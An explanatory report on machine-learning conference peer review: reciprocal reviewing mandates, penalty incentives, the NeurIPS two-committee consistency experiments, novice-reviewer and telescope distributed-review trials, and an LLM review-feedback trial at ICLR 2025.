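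This model treats the quality of each paper as given. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a game in which authors also adapt what they write. Low-effort papers written to win acceptance put pressure on reviewers, which can weaken the checking that would have discouraged such papers. Authors and reviewers who respond sensibly to their own incentives can therefore settle into a pattern that damages science.

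Reciprocal reviewing could slow the feedback by adding good reviewers and by making each submission more work for its authors. But ICLR's duty doubles to six reviews at the third paper and then stops rising, so someone on three papers can add 17 more without owing any more reviews. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, therefore predict that authors will stop at two papers or go well past three. Researchers will eventually be able to check this against ICLR's author lists.

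Bergstrom and Gross suspect that a journal that made submission more burdensome when others did not would lose strong authors, since they can get published in more competitive journals. This matters less for reviewing mandates because most of the major conferences have them. But venues that share reviewers still have too little reason to desk-reject weak papers, because each gets the full benefit of a review while using reviewer time that the others also need. A mandate makes a conference rely more on its own authors for reviews, but many of the same people submit to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR within a year, so these conferences still share reviewers.

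### Papers that keep coming back

Rejected papers often return to another conference and need new reviews. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, model an author who can send a paper to a prestigious conference, as many times as necessary, or to a safe venue that accepts everything. The author's choice depends on the value V of the prestigious conference, with the safe venue worth 1, and on a patience factor η, the share of its value that a publication keeps after a delay of one round. An author who knows how good the paper is will keep trying as long as

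chance of acceptance per round > (1 − η) ÷ (V − η)

Suppose the conference is worth three times as much as the safe venue and each delay reduces a paper's value by 10%. The author will then keep resubmitting any paper with more than about a 5% chance of acceptance. A paper at this limit needs 21 attempts on average, or 63 reviews at three per attempt. Real authors give up sooner and learn from their reviews, but the example shows why borderline papers account for so much of the reviewing load.

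Repeated resubmission also weakens a conference's standards. If reviewers are noisy and authors are patient, papers below the bar are eventually accepted by chance, so the conference must set its bar above the quality it wants. Zhang and colleagues call the difference the resubmission gap. It grows as reviewers become less accurate or the conference becomes more prestigious.

Using parameters estimated from ICLR reviews in 2020 and 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that going beyond three reviews per paper rarely improved the balance between quality and workload, while better reviews often improved it substantially. This weakens the case for mandates, which mainly increase the quantity of reviewing. A conference that already collects three reviews per paper benefits from required reviewers only if they reduce other reviewers' workload or judge papers well themselves. Zhang and colleagues warn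 against basing policy directly on their simplified model, though their reasoning about quality and quantity doesn't depend on precise parameters.

### What a penalty does to effort

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a threat affects conscripts. Each conscript has five papers to review and wants to minimise

hours spent reviewing + (chance of a penalty × hours they would give up to avoid it)

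Suppose an author assigned five reviews cares only about their own submissions and would give up 300 hours to protect them. The conference punishes anyone who abandons their reviews or writes only a line, and it catches half of them. Abandoning the reviews therefore carries an expected loss of 150 hours. Writing five superficial half-hour reviews takes 2.5 hours and carries no risk, so the author will do that. Doubling the penalty makes no difference, because the half-hour reviews are already safe. The penalty raises the minimum effort from nothing to half an hour per review, but it doesn't affect a conscientious reviewer who would spend three hours on each anyway.

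The threat of a penalty improves reviews only if the risk keeps falling as the reviewer puts in more work. Suppose area chairs flag poor reviews, and a half-hour review has a 2% chance of leading to a penalty while a three-hour review has a 1% chance. If the penalty is equivalent to losing 300 hours of work, spending the extra 2.5 hours saves an expected three hours, so a selfish reviewer would do it. A penalty this large can change behaviour even when the difference in risk is small.

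The remaining 1% is a problem because a careful reviewer with five papers would have almost a 5% chance of losing their own submissions by mistake. At a conference with 20,000 such reviewers, about 1,000 would lose theirs. Organisers therefore have good reason to reserve desk rejection for cases nobody can dispute. In *Position*, an opinion paper at ICML, Zhong (2026) similarly argues that desk rejection is too harsh for common faults, such as stock complaints that could apply to any paper, and calls for smaller, graduated penalties. Mistakes do less harm when penalties are smaller, so organisers can apply them to more reviews, but each penalty also gives reviewers less reason to work.

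One theoretical result is more encouraging. Xing and Brian report that Fernandes, Siderius and Singal found that rejecting the papers of reviewers who don't put in the effort achieves the best possible outcome when organisers can observe effort. But conferences see only the review, which can be fluent even if the reviewer spent little time on it.

Xing and Brian also show that the penalty concentrates risk. An author with five papers and a 2% chance of failing to review loses 0.1 papers on average whether the conference punishes each paper separately or all five together, but the variance of the loss is five times as high if it punishes them together. Co-authors share this risk even though they can't see whether the author is doing the reviews. In ICLR's 2026 submissions, Xing and Brian counted 899 papers whose only qualified author was on at least three papers, enough to risk desk rejection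 under the 2027 rule.

Language models make meeting the minimum much less work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models potential reviewers who can decline, do the work, or submit a report written by AI. When AI reports are unconvincing, only conscientious people accept. Once the reports are plausible enough, people who would have declined accept and submit them, so the journal gets more reviewers but a smaller share of them read the papers. A mandate has a similar effect because it penalizes people for declining.

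Hakobyan also considers an editor who detects and discards these reports. If half of the reviews are genuine and the editor catches half of the others, two-thirds of the remaining reviews are genuine, but the editor has discarded a quarter of the total. At a conference, somebody would have to write replacements.

### When extra reviewers help

Conscripts may be worse reviewers than volunteers and still improve decisions, because they leave the volunteers with less to do. Suppose volunteers have been writing all of a conference's reviews, and a mandate transfers 40% of the work to conscripts. Each volunteer's load falls by 40%, and Tang and colleagues' formula gives the reduction in their noise. If reviewers' errors are independent and the conference simply averages the ratings, decisions become more accurate when

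0.6 × (0.6^β)² + 0.4 × κ² < 1

Here κ is the conscripts' noise divided by the volunteers' noise before the mandate. The table shows how large κ can be before the mandate does harm.

| β | Reduction in volunteers' noise | How much noisier conscripts can be than the overloaded volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 26% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |

If a heavier reviewing load makes reviews much noisier, a conference can replace some volunteers with much weaker mandatory reviewers without increasing the noise overall. The ICLR estimate suggests that load has little effect, in which case the mandatory reviewers must be nearly as good as the volunteers they replace.

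The requirement is also looser where there aren't enough volunteers. Adding a third review to a paper that has two makes the average rating more accurate unless the third reviewer's noise is over 58% higher than that of the others. Ordinary reviewers aren't very accurate themselves. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), which considers having authors sort short summaries of each other's papers, uses a model in which a single full review has a correlation of only about 0.54 with a paper's quality.

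The quality of required reviewers depends on whom the mandate covers. Zhong points out that some authors contributed only a specialised component to a paper and are poor judges of general machine learning research. Under a strict mandate they can't decline, even when they know they have little to offer. But a mandate also brings in experienced people who are capable of reviewing and have never volunteered.

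ICLR seems to have enough qualified authors to be selective. Xing and Brian applied the 2027 rules to the conference's 2026 submissions and found that about 65% of authors qualified to review and only 8.7% of papers had no qualified author. Many of the 20% of papers with no author on the reviewer list therefore had a qualified author. If every qualified author had written three reviews, the conference would have had about 166% of the reviews it needed.

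The actual rule supplies 84% of the reviews needed, about 12,000 too few, and 81% of authors do not have to review. If a paper's coauthors all share responsibility for the reviews it uses, people with three or more papers, as a group, already contribute about 24,000 more reviews than they use. Most of the unused reviewing capacity is among authors with one or two papers.

A mandate is most likely to help if volunteers are scarce or badly overloaded and the conference uses the larger pool to choose suitable reviewers. It is likely to do harm if it replaces willing specialists with reluctant reviewers from other topics. Even a successful mandate only reduces errors that differ between reviewers. If nobody checks a proof or reruns the code, adding another reviewer who does neither won't make the published papers more reliable.

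### Judging one's competitors

Reciprocal reviewing also creates a conflict of interest, since authors judge papers that compete with their own. In *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment on the peer review of art in which competition led reviewers to behave strategically and made their evaluations less fair. *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists* (2010) argues that peer review works well only when no referees pursue their own interests.

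Reviewers have less incentive to get a rival paper rejected unfairly when more papers compete for the same places. Suppose a reviewer at a conference with 20,000 papers does this to one that would otherwise have been accepted, and the organisers give its place to one of 1,000 borderline papers. If the reviewer's own paper is among them, its chance of acceptance rises by 0.1 percentage points. Getting six papers rejected would raise that chance by about 0.6 points. If the conference has no fixed number of places, the reviewer's paper gains nothing.

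The calculation is very different if an area chair accepts three of ten similar papers and one of the ten is the reviewer's own. Getting one rival paper rejected raises the reviewer's chance of acceptance from 30% to 33%, and getting four rejected raises it to 50%. Conferences can avoid most of this incentive by applying a common standard to all papers instead of giving each area chair a quota. Even then, a reviewer may want to delay a rival group's work for other reasons, such as to claim an idea first, and that motive is no weaker at a large conference.

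The best-known remedy is to split authors and papers into groups so that nobody's reviews can affect their own paper. Xu and colleagues use two groups and put each person in the same group as all of their papers. Members of each group review only the other group's papers. The organisers rank the two sets of papers separately and combine the rankings in a fixed pattern, such as alternating between them. A reviewer who marks down a paper can therefore change only the order of the other group's papers. The fixed pattern misplaces some papers if one group happens to be stronger, but when differences in quality are random, this error becomes small relative to the length of the list as the conference grows.

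Splitting the conference into groups can match papers with less suitable reviewers, since the best expert on a paper may be in the same group and so unable to review it. Using data on 911 papers from ICLR 2018, Xu and colleagues found that splitting reduced the similarity between papers and their reviewers' own publications by 11%.

Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, calculated how much match quality could be lost by splitting reviewers into groups. A random split into two equal halves keeps, on average, at least half of the best possible match quality. If everyone reviews three papers, no method of splitting can guarantee more than four-sevenths. These guarantees assume that each person has written exactly one paper, but the methods also assigned reviewers with high expertise when tested on ICLR 2018 data.

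Co-authorship makes large conferences harder to split into groups. Papers that share an author who reviews must go in the same group, as must any papers linked to them through other authors. At ICLR 2017, the largest linked cluster had 133 of the 489 papers. Xu and colleagues found that excusing 50 of the most prolific authors from reviewing, about 3.5% of all authors, reduced the largest cluster to 18 papers. Excusing prolific authors would be hard to combine with ICLR's current mandate, which gets more than four-fifths of its required reviews from people with three or more papers.

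## Experiments in which two committees judged the same papers

The models in the previous section depend on how noisy reviewers are. The most direct way to measure this noise is to have two committees judge the same papers independently. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021, and both times a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

### How NeurIPS duplicated papers

Neil Lawrence and Corinna Cortes chaired the 2014 conference. As Lawrence (2022) explains in *The NeurIPS Experiment*, they split the programme committee in two, assigning reviewers at random but placing some by hand so that both halves had experts in every area. They then picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for both halves to review. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

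The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment at a conference more than five times as large. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that they chose 10% of submissions at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then duplicated each paper and randomly divided these people between the two copies, which also had different senior area chairs. They did not tell the committees about the experiment. When the first reviews came out, 882 duplicated papers were still under review.

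In both years, the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. This rule added 92 papers to the 2021 programme.

The authors had to know about the experiment because they received two sets of reviews. The 2021 chairs asked them to answer each set independently, but some authors told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented on that copy alone. This probably made the committees disagree somewhat more. It may also explain why the committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the duplicated papers, while the conference accepted 25.8% of the others.

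### Who did the reviewing

Neither conference had a reviewing mandate like those of 2025 and 2026. In 2014, area chairs suggested reviewers, and when that didn't produce enough, Cortes and Lawrence invited earlier NeurIPS authors. They looked for people with at least two papers at NeurIPS or other leading venues. They ended up with 1,474 reviewers and gave most of them four papers and nobody more than five.

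By 2021, NeurIPS was relying more openly on its authors to review. Synced (2020) reported that the 2020 conference was the first to require all authors to agree to review if asked. That year, NeurIPS threatened to desk-reject papers if their authors failed to register, but not if they registered and then reviewed badly. In its 2021 *Call For Papers*, NeurIPS only requested that authors help if asked, without setting a number of reviews or a penalty. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote in *NeurIPS 2021* that the chairs expected many newcomers and were preparing a tutorial for them.

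The experiments measured reviewing under a system in which organisers invited reviewers, who could decline. Some of the 2021 reviewers may have felt obliged to accept because they had submitted papers, but submitting did not commit them to a fixed number of reviews.

### Half of the accepted list

The two committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014 and on 203 of the 882 papers (23.0%) in 2021. These percentages include the many papers that both committees rejected. The committees disagreed much more often about the accepted papers, which are the only ones that readers of the conference's proceedings see.

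Suppose a share *d* of all papers gets opposite decisions and each committee accepts a share *a*. Every paper with opposite decisions is on exactly one of the two accepted lists. On average, then, each list contains *d*/2 of all papers that the other list lacks, and the share of the accepted list that would change in a rerun is

*d* ÷ (2*a*)

In 2021, this is 0.230 ÷ (2 × 0.227), or about 51%. In 2014 it is 0.259 ÷ (2 × 0.262), or about 49%.

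If both committees had drawn lots instead of reading the papers, they would have disagreed on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, where *a* is the acceptance rate. The share of accepted papers that would change is then 1 − *a*, which is 77% for 2021 and 74% for 2014. The reviewers did better than a lottery, but turnover was only about a third lower.

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, if only orals and spotlights counted |
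|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 | 882 |
| Papers each committee accepted | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 | 29 and 25 |
| Papers both committees accepted | 22 | 99 | 3 |
| Opposite decisions (*d*) | 25.9% | 23.0% | 5.4% |
| Average acceptance rate (*a*) | 26.2% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| Accepted list that would change | 49% | 51% | 89% |
| The same, if committees drew lots | 74% | 77% | 97% |

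The two committees' decisions were still correlated. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected.

Many of the disagreements were also close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting cases where one committee narrowly accepted a paper and the other rejected it, or one narrowly rejected it and the other accepted it as an ordinary poster, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. These close calls matter to authors, but they aren't evidence that the committees held opposite views of a paper's quality.

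Beygelzimer and colleagues saw no evidence that growth had made decisions more or less noisy, because the results for the two years were so similar. The comparison is weak, because the 166 papers in the 2014 experiment are too few to measure disagreement precisely. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 33% for 2014 and 20% to 26% for 2021. Disagreement could plausibly have fallen by as much as ten percentage points or risen by as much as four.

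The experiments also did not test the effect of overloading reviewers. OpenReview's *NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report* lists 37,284 reviews for the 2021 conference. With only as many reviewers as in 2014, each would have had to write about 25, so NeurIPS must have recruited far more people as it grew. The similar results fit the view that a conference can grow without becoming less consistent, provided it finds enough reviewers.

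### Stricter conferences would be more arbitrary

NeurIPS chooses a few of its accepted papers for talks, called orals and spotlights, and presents the rest as posters. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. If the conference had accepted only papers chosen for talks, a rerun would have changed about 89% of the programme. Each committee also rejected more than half of the papers the other recommended as spotlights, 13 of 25 in one case and 13 of 23 in the other.

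Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested smaller changes. The committees' actual decisions produced 35% less disagreement than chance. Also rejecting the posters that area chairs had marked as possible rejections would have reduced that gap to 25%, while accepting the rejected papers marked as possible posters would have left it at 35%. These figures are approximate because area chairs sometimes changed a decision late without updating the mark.

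The chairs concluded that a much more selective conference would choose papers much more arbitrarily, while one that accepted more papers might not be appreciably less arbitrary. The fuller analysis, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), reached the same conclusion about selectivity.

Reviewers may find it easier to recognise a weak paper than to choose among good ones. Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no correlation with the number of citations. Among rejected papers later published elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more impact. Citations measure attention, which a flawed paper can also attract, so this is evidence about how well reviewers predict influence, not how well they detect errors.

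### Discussion barely brought the committees together

The 2021 experiment also compared scores before and after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. With 882 papers, the sampling error on either figure is about 0.02, so the change may be due to chance.

Discussion brings the reviewers of a single paper closer together. Huang cites a study of ICLR that found about 9% to 10% less disagreement among reviewers after the rebuttal. If reviewers were converging on the paper's merits, two committees discussing the same paper should also have moved closer together, but Arbuzov and colleagues point out that the NeurIPS committees finished about as far apart as they started. Some reviewers probably defer to a colleague or settle on a compromise, and a different committee would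 reach a different result. Agreement among four reviewers after a discussion therefore gives an area chair less evidence than four independent judgments would.

Discussion can still be worthwhile because it may expose serious errors that change the decisions on a few papers, without much affecting the correlation across hundreds.

The correlation also gives a rough idea of what additional reviews could achieve. Suppose a committee's average score is the sum of a part that any committee would share and an independent error. A correlation of 0.575 then means that the shared part accounts for 57.5% of the variation in average scores. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* gives a similar correlation of 0.55 for 2014, using scores that Cortes and Lawrence had adjusted for harsh and lenient reviewers.

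Under the same assumption, doubling the number of reviews per paper would halve the error variance and raise the correlation to

(2 × 0.575) ÷ (1 + 0.575) = 0.73

Huang found that most papers at NeurIPS 2021 had at least four reviews, so a mandate that doubled the supply of reviews would give them about eight each. If review quality stayed the same, average scores followed a bell curve and each committee accepted the top 22.7%, the share of the accepted list that changed when a different committee judged the same papers would fall from about 50% to about 39%.

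### Neither committee had the right answer

The experiments measure how much a decision depends on the choice of committee, but not which committee was right. The 2021 chairs tried to learn more by showing area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and discussion. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers, but heard from both committees on only 18. In 48% of responses, the respondent said the paper was borderline and could have been accepted or rejected. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Those who responded may have been unusually diligent, and they may also have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

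Some disagreements were about taste, such as how much a contribution was worth. Others arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Those cases matter most for the soundness of the published record. The conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them. In two more cases, the committees couldn't agree on whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions that the committees set together.

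The four fatal flaws among 203 disputed papers can't be used to estimate how many unsound papers are accepted, because the count leaves out any flaw that both committees overlooked. Measuring soundness would require independent checks of the accepted papers' proofs, code and data.

### No repeat since 2021

No machine learning conference appears to have repeated the two-committee design since 2021. Huang wrote in October 2026 that the two NeurIPS experiments were still the only direct measurements of how often a new set of reviewers would change a decision. A month later, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* still used them to calibrate its model of a conference. Researchers have simulated reruns of ICLR from its public ratings, but the results depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave.

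Recent experiments have tested language models in peer review. In 2026, NeurIPS randomly assigned participating reviewers to work with or without a language model, and asked area chairs to assess the resulting reviews. *APRES* (2026) adapted the two-committee experiments to committees of language models, which agreed with each other more than the human committees had. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they judge papers correctly.

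The available baseline predates the mandates of 2025 and 2026, so nobody can use it to measure how compulsory reviewing affected consistency. Repeating the experiment now would be of limited use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disagreement from 23% to 26%, a conference would need about 3,200 duplicated papers in each of the two years it compared. At four reviews per paper, that is about 12,800 extra reviews a year, and the community is already short of reviewers. The comparison also could not separate the effect of the mandate from other changes between the two years, including the spread of language models.

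Organisers could avoid that last problem by running both systems in the same year. They could send some duplicated papers to two committees of volunteers and others to two committees of reciprocal reviewers, then compare how often each pair disagreed. They would still need thousands of papers to detect a small difference, but far fewer to detect a large one.

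## Experiments that changed who reviews, or how

No machine learning conference appears to have run a randomised trial of mandatory reviewing, in which some qualified authors are required to review, others are only invited, and their reviews are compared. The conferences with mandates applied them to everyone covered at once, so they had no comparison group. The nearest evidence from machine learning conferences comes from experiments that changed who the reviewers were, what help they received or which tools they could use. Astronomers have come closest to testing mandatory reviewing, because one observatory rejects the proposals of applicants who fail to review.

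### Novices who passed a test

*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at ICML 2020 to find out whether the conference could use reviewers its normal criteria would exclude. The researchers wrote to master's and junior doctoral students at five large US universities, and 200 responded. Instead of counting publications, the researchers asked each candidate to review one of 19 papers as if it were an ICML submission.

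Of the 200 candidates, 13 dropped out by not saying which papers they wanted to review. The other 187 each received a paper, and 134 of them wrote a review. The papers' authors, the research team and an outside expert then judged the text of the reviews, ignoring the scores. They picked the 52 candidates whose reviews they had all praised, and all 52 joined the ICML reviewer pool. Only 12% of the 52 would have met ICML's criteria for self-nominated reviewers, which were two papers at leading venues and some earlier reviewing.

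The organisers also mentored the novices, giving each a senior researcher to consult, examples of how to lead a discussion, and more reminders than other reviewers got. Many of the first drafts were about the authors instead of the paper, so the mentors asked for changes. Mentoring all 52 took about half as much time as one area chair's job.

Each novice reviewed three papers as an extra, fourth reviewer. Area chairs, who did not know which reviewers were novices, rated each review from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations).

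| | Novices | Reviewers the chairs invited | Reviewers who nominated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 52 | 2,060 | 952 |
| Area chairs' rating (1 to 3) | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| Review length, in characters | 4,759 | 2,953 | 2,647 |
| Joined the discussion of a paper | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| Revised the review after the rebuttal | 61% | 47% | 34% |
| Self-rated expertise (1 to 4) | 2.83 | 3.01 | 2.92 |

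The novices' universities don't explain the gap, since the 305 regular reviewers from the same five universities averaged only 2.11. The novices did have easier conditions. The organisers assigned them three papers each by hand, while regular reviewers had an average of 5.4. Novices had bid for 99% of the papers they received, compared with 88% for regular reviewers.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure. The organisers did not tell area chairs what "quality" meant. The novices' reviews were two-thirds longer than average, and Dudík and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. Length alone may therefore explain some of the difference between the novices' ratings and those of other reviewers.

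### Why selected volunteers are a poor guide to conscripts

These 52 reviewers came from a pool of 187 students who had all volunteered, and almost all of whom were assigned a paper they had requested. Even so, 53 never submitted their single review, despite a 16-day extension. Another 82 submitted one but were not selected, and the papers' authors found serious factual errors and dismissive criticism in some of the reviews. A mandate covering these students would have had none of these filters, so it would have drawn reviewers from all three groups.

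Selection alone could account for the novices' lead. The published confidence intervals imply that area chairs' ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the novices led the regular pool as a whole, which averaged 2.08, by about a third of a standard deviation. If reviewers' ability follows a bell curve and the trial review had a modest correlation of 0.35 with the quality of later reviewing, picking the best 52 of 134 people would raise the average by about the same amount. On these assumptions, the 134 students as a group would have been no better than regular reviewers, and the mentoring would have added nothing.

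Stelmakh and colleagues expected students to see a place in the ICML reviewer pool as recognition of their expertise, whereas authors who are required to review do so to protect their own papers. The students may also have worked harder because they knew researchers were watching them, or because they were reviewing for the first time. At NeurIPS 2020, area chairs judged reviews by first-time reviewers to be better than those by people who had reviewed for big conferences before.

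The experiment is more informative about how to choose reviewers. Most mandates use paper counts to determine who is qualified, which would have excluded most of the novices. A trial review identified good reviewers whom the usual criteria would have missed. Stelmakh and colleagues think the method could supply several hundred reviewers a year, a small share of the total for a conference that needs 20,000.

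### Authors compared with invited reviewers

Two comparisons at NeurIPS come closer to reciprocal reviewing, though neither was a randomised experiment. In 2016, the organisers asked for at least one author of each submission to volunteer as a reviewer. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, this produced 1,176 of the conference's 3,242 reviewers, 70% of them doctoral students. The volunteers' scores were much like those of invited reviewers, apart from slightly harsher marks for clarity, and they agreed with other reviewers about as often as invited reviewers did. The analysis did not cover the text of their reviews.

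At NeurIPS 2020, where authors had to agree to review if asked, area chairs rated authors' reviews only marginally worse than those by invited reviewers. This is probably the most relevant result from a machine learning conference, and it suggests that drawing on authors lowers review quality only slightly. But NeurIPS did not yet punish authors for reviewing badly, and nobody reports how many of them would have volunteered anyway. Self-nominated reviewers at ICML 2020 had a similar small disadvantage even though they were all volunteers, so the gap at NeurIPS may have more to do with seniority than with compulsion.

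### Astronomers who review their rivals

Astronomers apply for time on large telescopes by writing short proposals, which a panel of experts traditionally ranks. Merrifield and Saari proposed an alternative in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), after one of them received 113 proposals to assess. Anyone who submits a proposal would agree to review a fixed number of others, and anyone who submits two would review twice as many. Astronomers call this distributed peer review, and it closely resembles the reciprocal reviewing that conferences later adopted.

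The Gemini Observatory uses reciprocal reviewing for a fast-turnaround channel that can award up to 10% of its telescope time. The US National Science Foundation tried it in 2013 on 131 engineering grant applications but never published a report.

Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues ran a more informative trial at the European Southern Observatory, described in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). They recruited 172 applicants, each with one proposal, and assigned each of them eight of the others' proposals to review. All but five finished their reviews. The observatory's expert panels reviewed the same proposals as usual, and only the panels' rankings affected who got telescope time.

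To compare the two systems, Kerzendorf and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters. Of the proposals that the applicants put in the top quarter, the experts had put 37% in their own top quarter before their panels met. Random rankings would give 25%. Simulations of two expert groups of the same sizes gave about 51%, with a typical error of 11 percentage points, so 37% is low but could be random variation.

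The applicants were also about as consistent with each other as the experts were. When Kerzendorf and colleagues drew two groups of three reviewers for the same proposals, the groups agreed on about 40% of the top quarter, whether the reviewers were applicants or experts.

The experts then met to discuss the proposals, and their final ranking had little in common with the applicants'. Only 26% of the proposals in the applicants' top quarter were in the panels' final top quarter, though agreement on the bottom quarter was 44%. The meetings also changed the panels' own rankings considerably, since only 64% of the proposals in their first top quarter stayed there. These data don't show whether discussion corrected mistakes or introduced new ones.

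The European trial used volunteers and had no consequences. ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile, made the system compulsory. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) describes a pilot on 249 proposals, after which ALMA adopted distributed review for most proposals in 2021 and nearly all a year later. The lead applicant names a member of the team, who ranks ten other proposals and comments on each. If that person doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's proposal, whatever its merit.

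*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares five years of compulsory reviewing by applicants for telescope time with eight years of expert panels, using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. It measures how often two reviewers who had read the same two proposals put them in the same order. Compulsory reviewers agreed 56% to 57% of the time, as did expert panellists before their discussions, while chance would give 50%. After discussion, panellists agreed 63% to 71% of the time. That rise may mean little, since discussion at NeurIPS 2021 did not make separate committees agree more.

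People required to review were about as consistent as experts working alone, but neither group was very consistent. Under the compulsory system, about 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank.

In 2025, ALMA received 15,931 of the 15,950 reviews it needed. The threat of a penalty may not explain much of this, since 97% of the European volunteers finished their reviews without such a threat.

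That year Carpenter and Corvillón also asked reviewers to rate comments that others had written on the same proposals, without showing them who wrote each comment or the rank that went with it. They judged 54% of the comments high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality. At that rate, about 1,600 reviews a year would be poor. Only 21% of reviewers took part in the survey, and they were more engaged than the rest. ALMA penalizes people who don't submit their reviews, but not those who submit careless ones. There are no comparable ratings from the years of expert panels, so nobody can tell whether mandatory reviewing made the comments worse.

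### Does expertise matter?

Many authors who are required to review get papers outside their speciality. The two observatories asked reviewers how well they knew each topic and reached different conclusions about how much that knowledge matters.

In the European trial, experts rarely wrote unhelpful comments, while graduate students and people with little knowledge of the topic rarely wrote very helpful ones. When asked how well they had judged proposals outside their field, 75 of 147 participants said they had struggled, and another 16 feared they might have been unfair.

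At ALMA, ratings of the comments barely depended on the reviewer's self-rated expertise or career stage. The choice of raters may explain the difference from the European results. The European applicants rated advice about their own proposals, which they knew thoroughly, whereas ALMA's raters were other reviewers, many of whom may have known the topic no better than the person they were rating. However, the European applicants also knew how well their proposals had done, and seldom called a comment very helpful if their proposal had ended up in the bottom quarter. Carpenter and Corvillón found the same bias when ALMA used applicants as raters. If non-experts write comments that only a specialist can recognise as shallow, conference area chairs who handle a dozen papers each might not notice.

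### How telescope proposals differ from papers

A telescope proposal is a plan, so a reviewer has no proofs, code or results to check. In the European trial, 103 of 147 participants spent 45 minutes or less on each proposal, while estimates for reviewing a machine learning paper run to three or four hours. Required reviewers have less to gain by cutting corners on a shorter task. Because reviewers only judged whether an idea was promising, the results don't show whether required reviewers catch errors.

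ALMA also collects ten reviews per proposal, far more than conferences collect per paper. The average of ten independent ranks has about 45% less random error than the average of three. A conference with 20,000 papers would need 200,000 reviews to match this. Teams write ten reviews for each proposal they submit, and ALMA exempts only its largest projects, about 2% of the total. Most conference mandates match the reviews authors write to the reviews their papers receive much less closely.

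Astronomy is also a smaller community. ALMA has about 1,100 reviewers a year, while ICML had more than 17,000, so reputation may do more to keep astronomers honest.

The ALMA before-and-after comparison makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing who reviewed, because the observatory began hiding applicants' names from reviewers at the same time. Carpenter and Corvillón attribute some differences between the two periods to anonymity, such as the worse results of the most experienced applicants.

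They also suggest that reviewing ten rivals' proposals may have taught applicants what a strong one looks like, a benefit conferences rarely measure. Proposals from East Asia rose in the rankings from the second year of compulsory reviewing. The evidence is thin, since applicants from Chile did the same reviewing and did not improve.

### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

A conference could instead try to improve the reviews its existing reviewers write. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this at ICLR 2025 (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). Their system of five cooperating language models read a paper and a review of it, then suggested how the reviewer could improve the review. It looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, but did not add its own criticisms of the paper.

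The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. The system could comment on all of a paper's reviews in the first group, half of them in the second and none in the third. Its suggestions arrived about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them, and reviewers could ignore them.

Of 44,831 reviews, the researchers selected 22,467 for feedback and gave feedback on 18,946 of them. Most of the other selected reviews needed no changes. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group over the same period. Before the rebuttal, reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words, compared with seven for control reviews. Authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% more in response.

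These averages include everyone selected for feedback, whether or not they used it, which keeps the comparison fair. The more favorable figures cover only some of these reviewers. Those who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words on average, but they chose to revise, and people who submitted early were more likely to revise. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had accepted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't describe a typical review.

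The feedback had little or no effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the rest. The difference is not statistically significant, though the trial could not rule out a real effect of up to about three percentage points.

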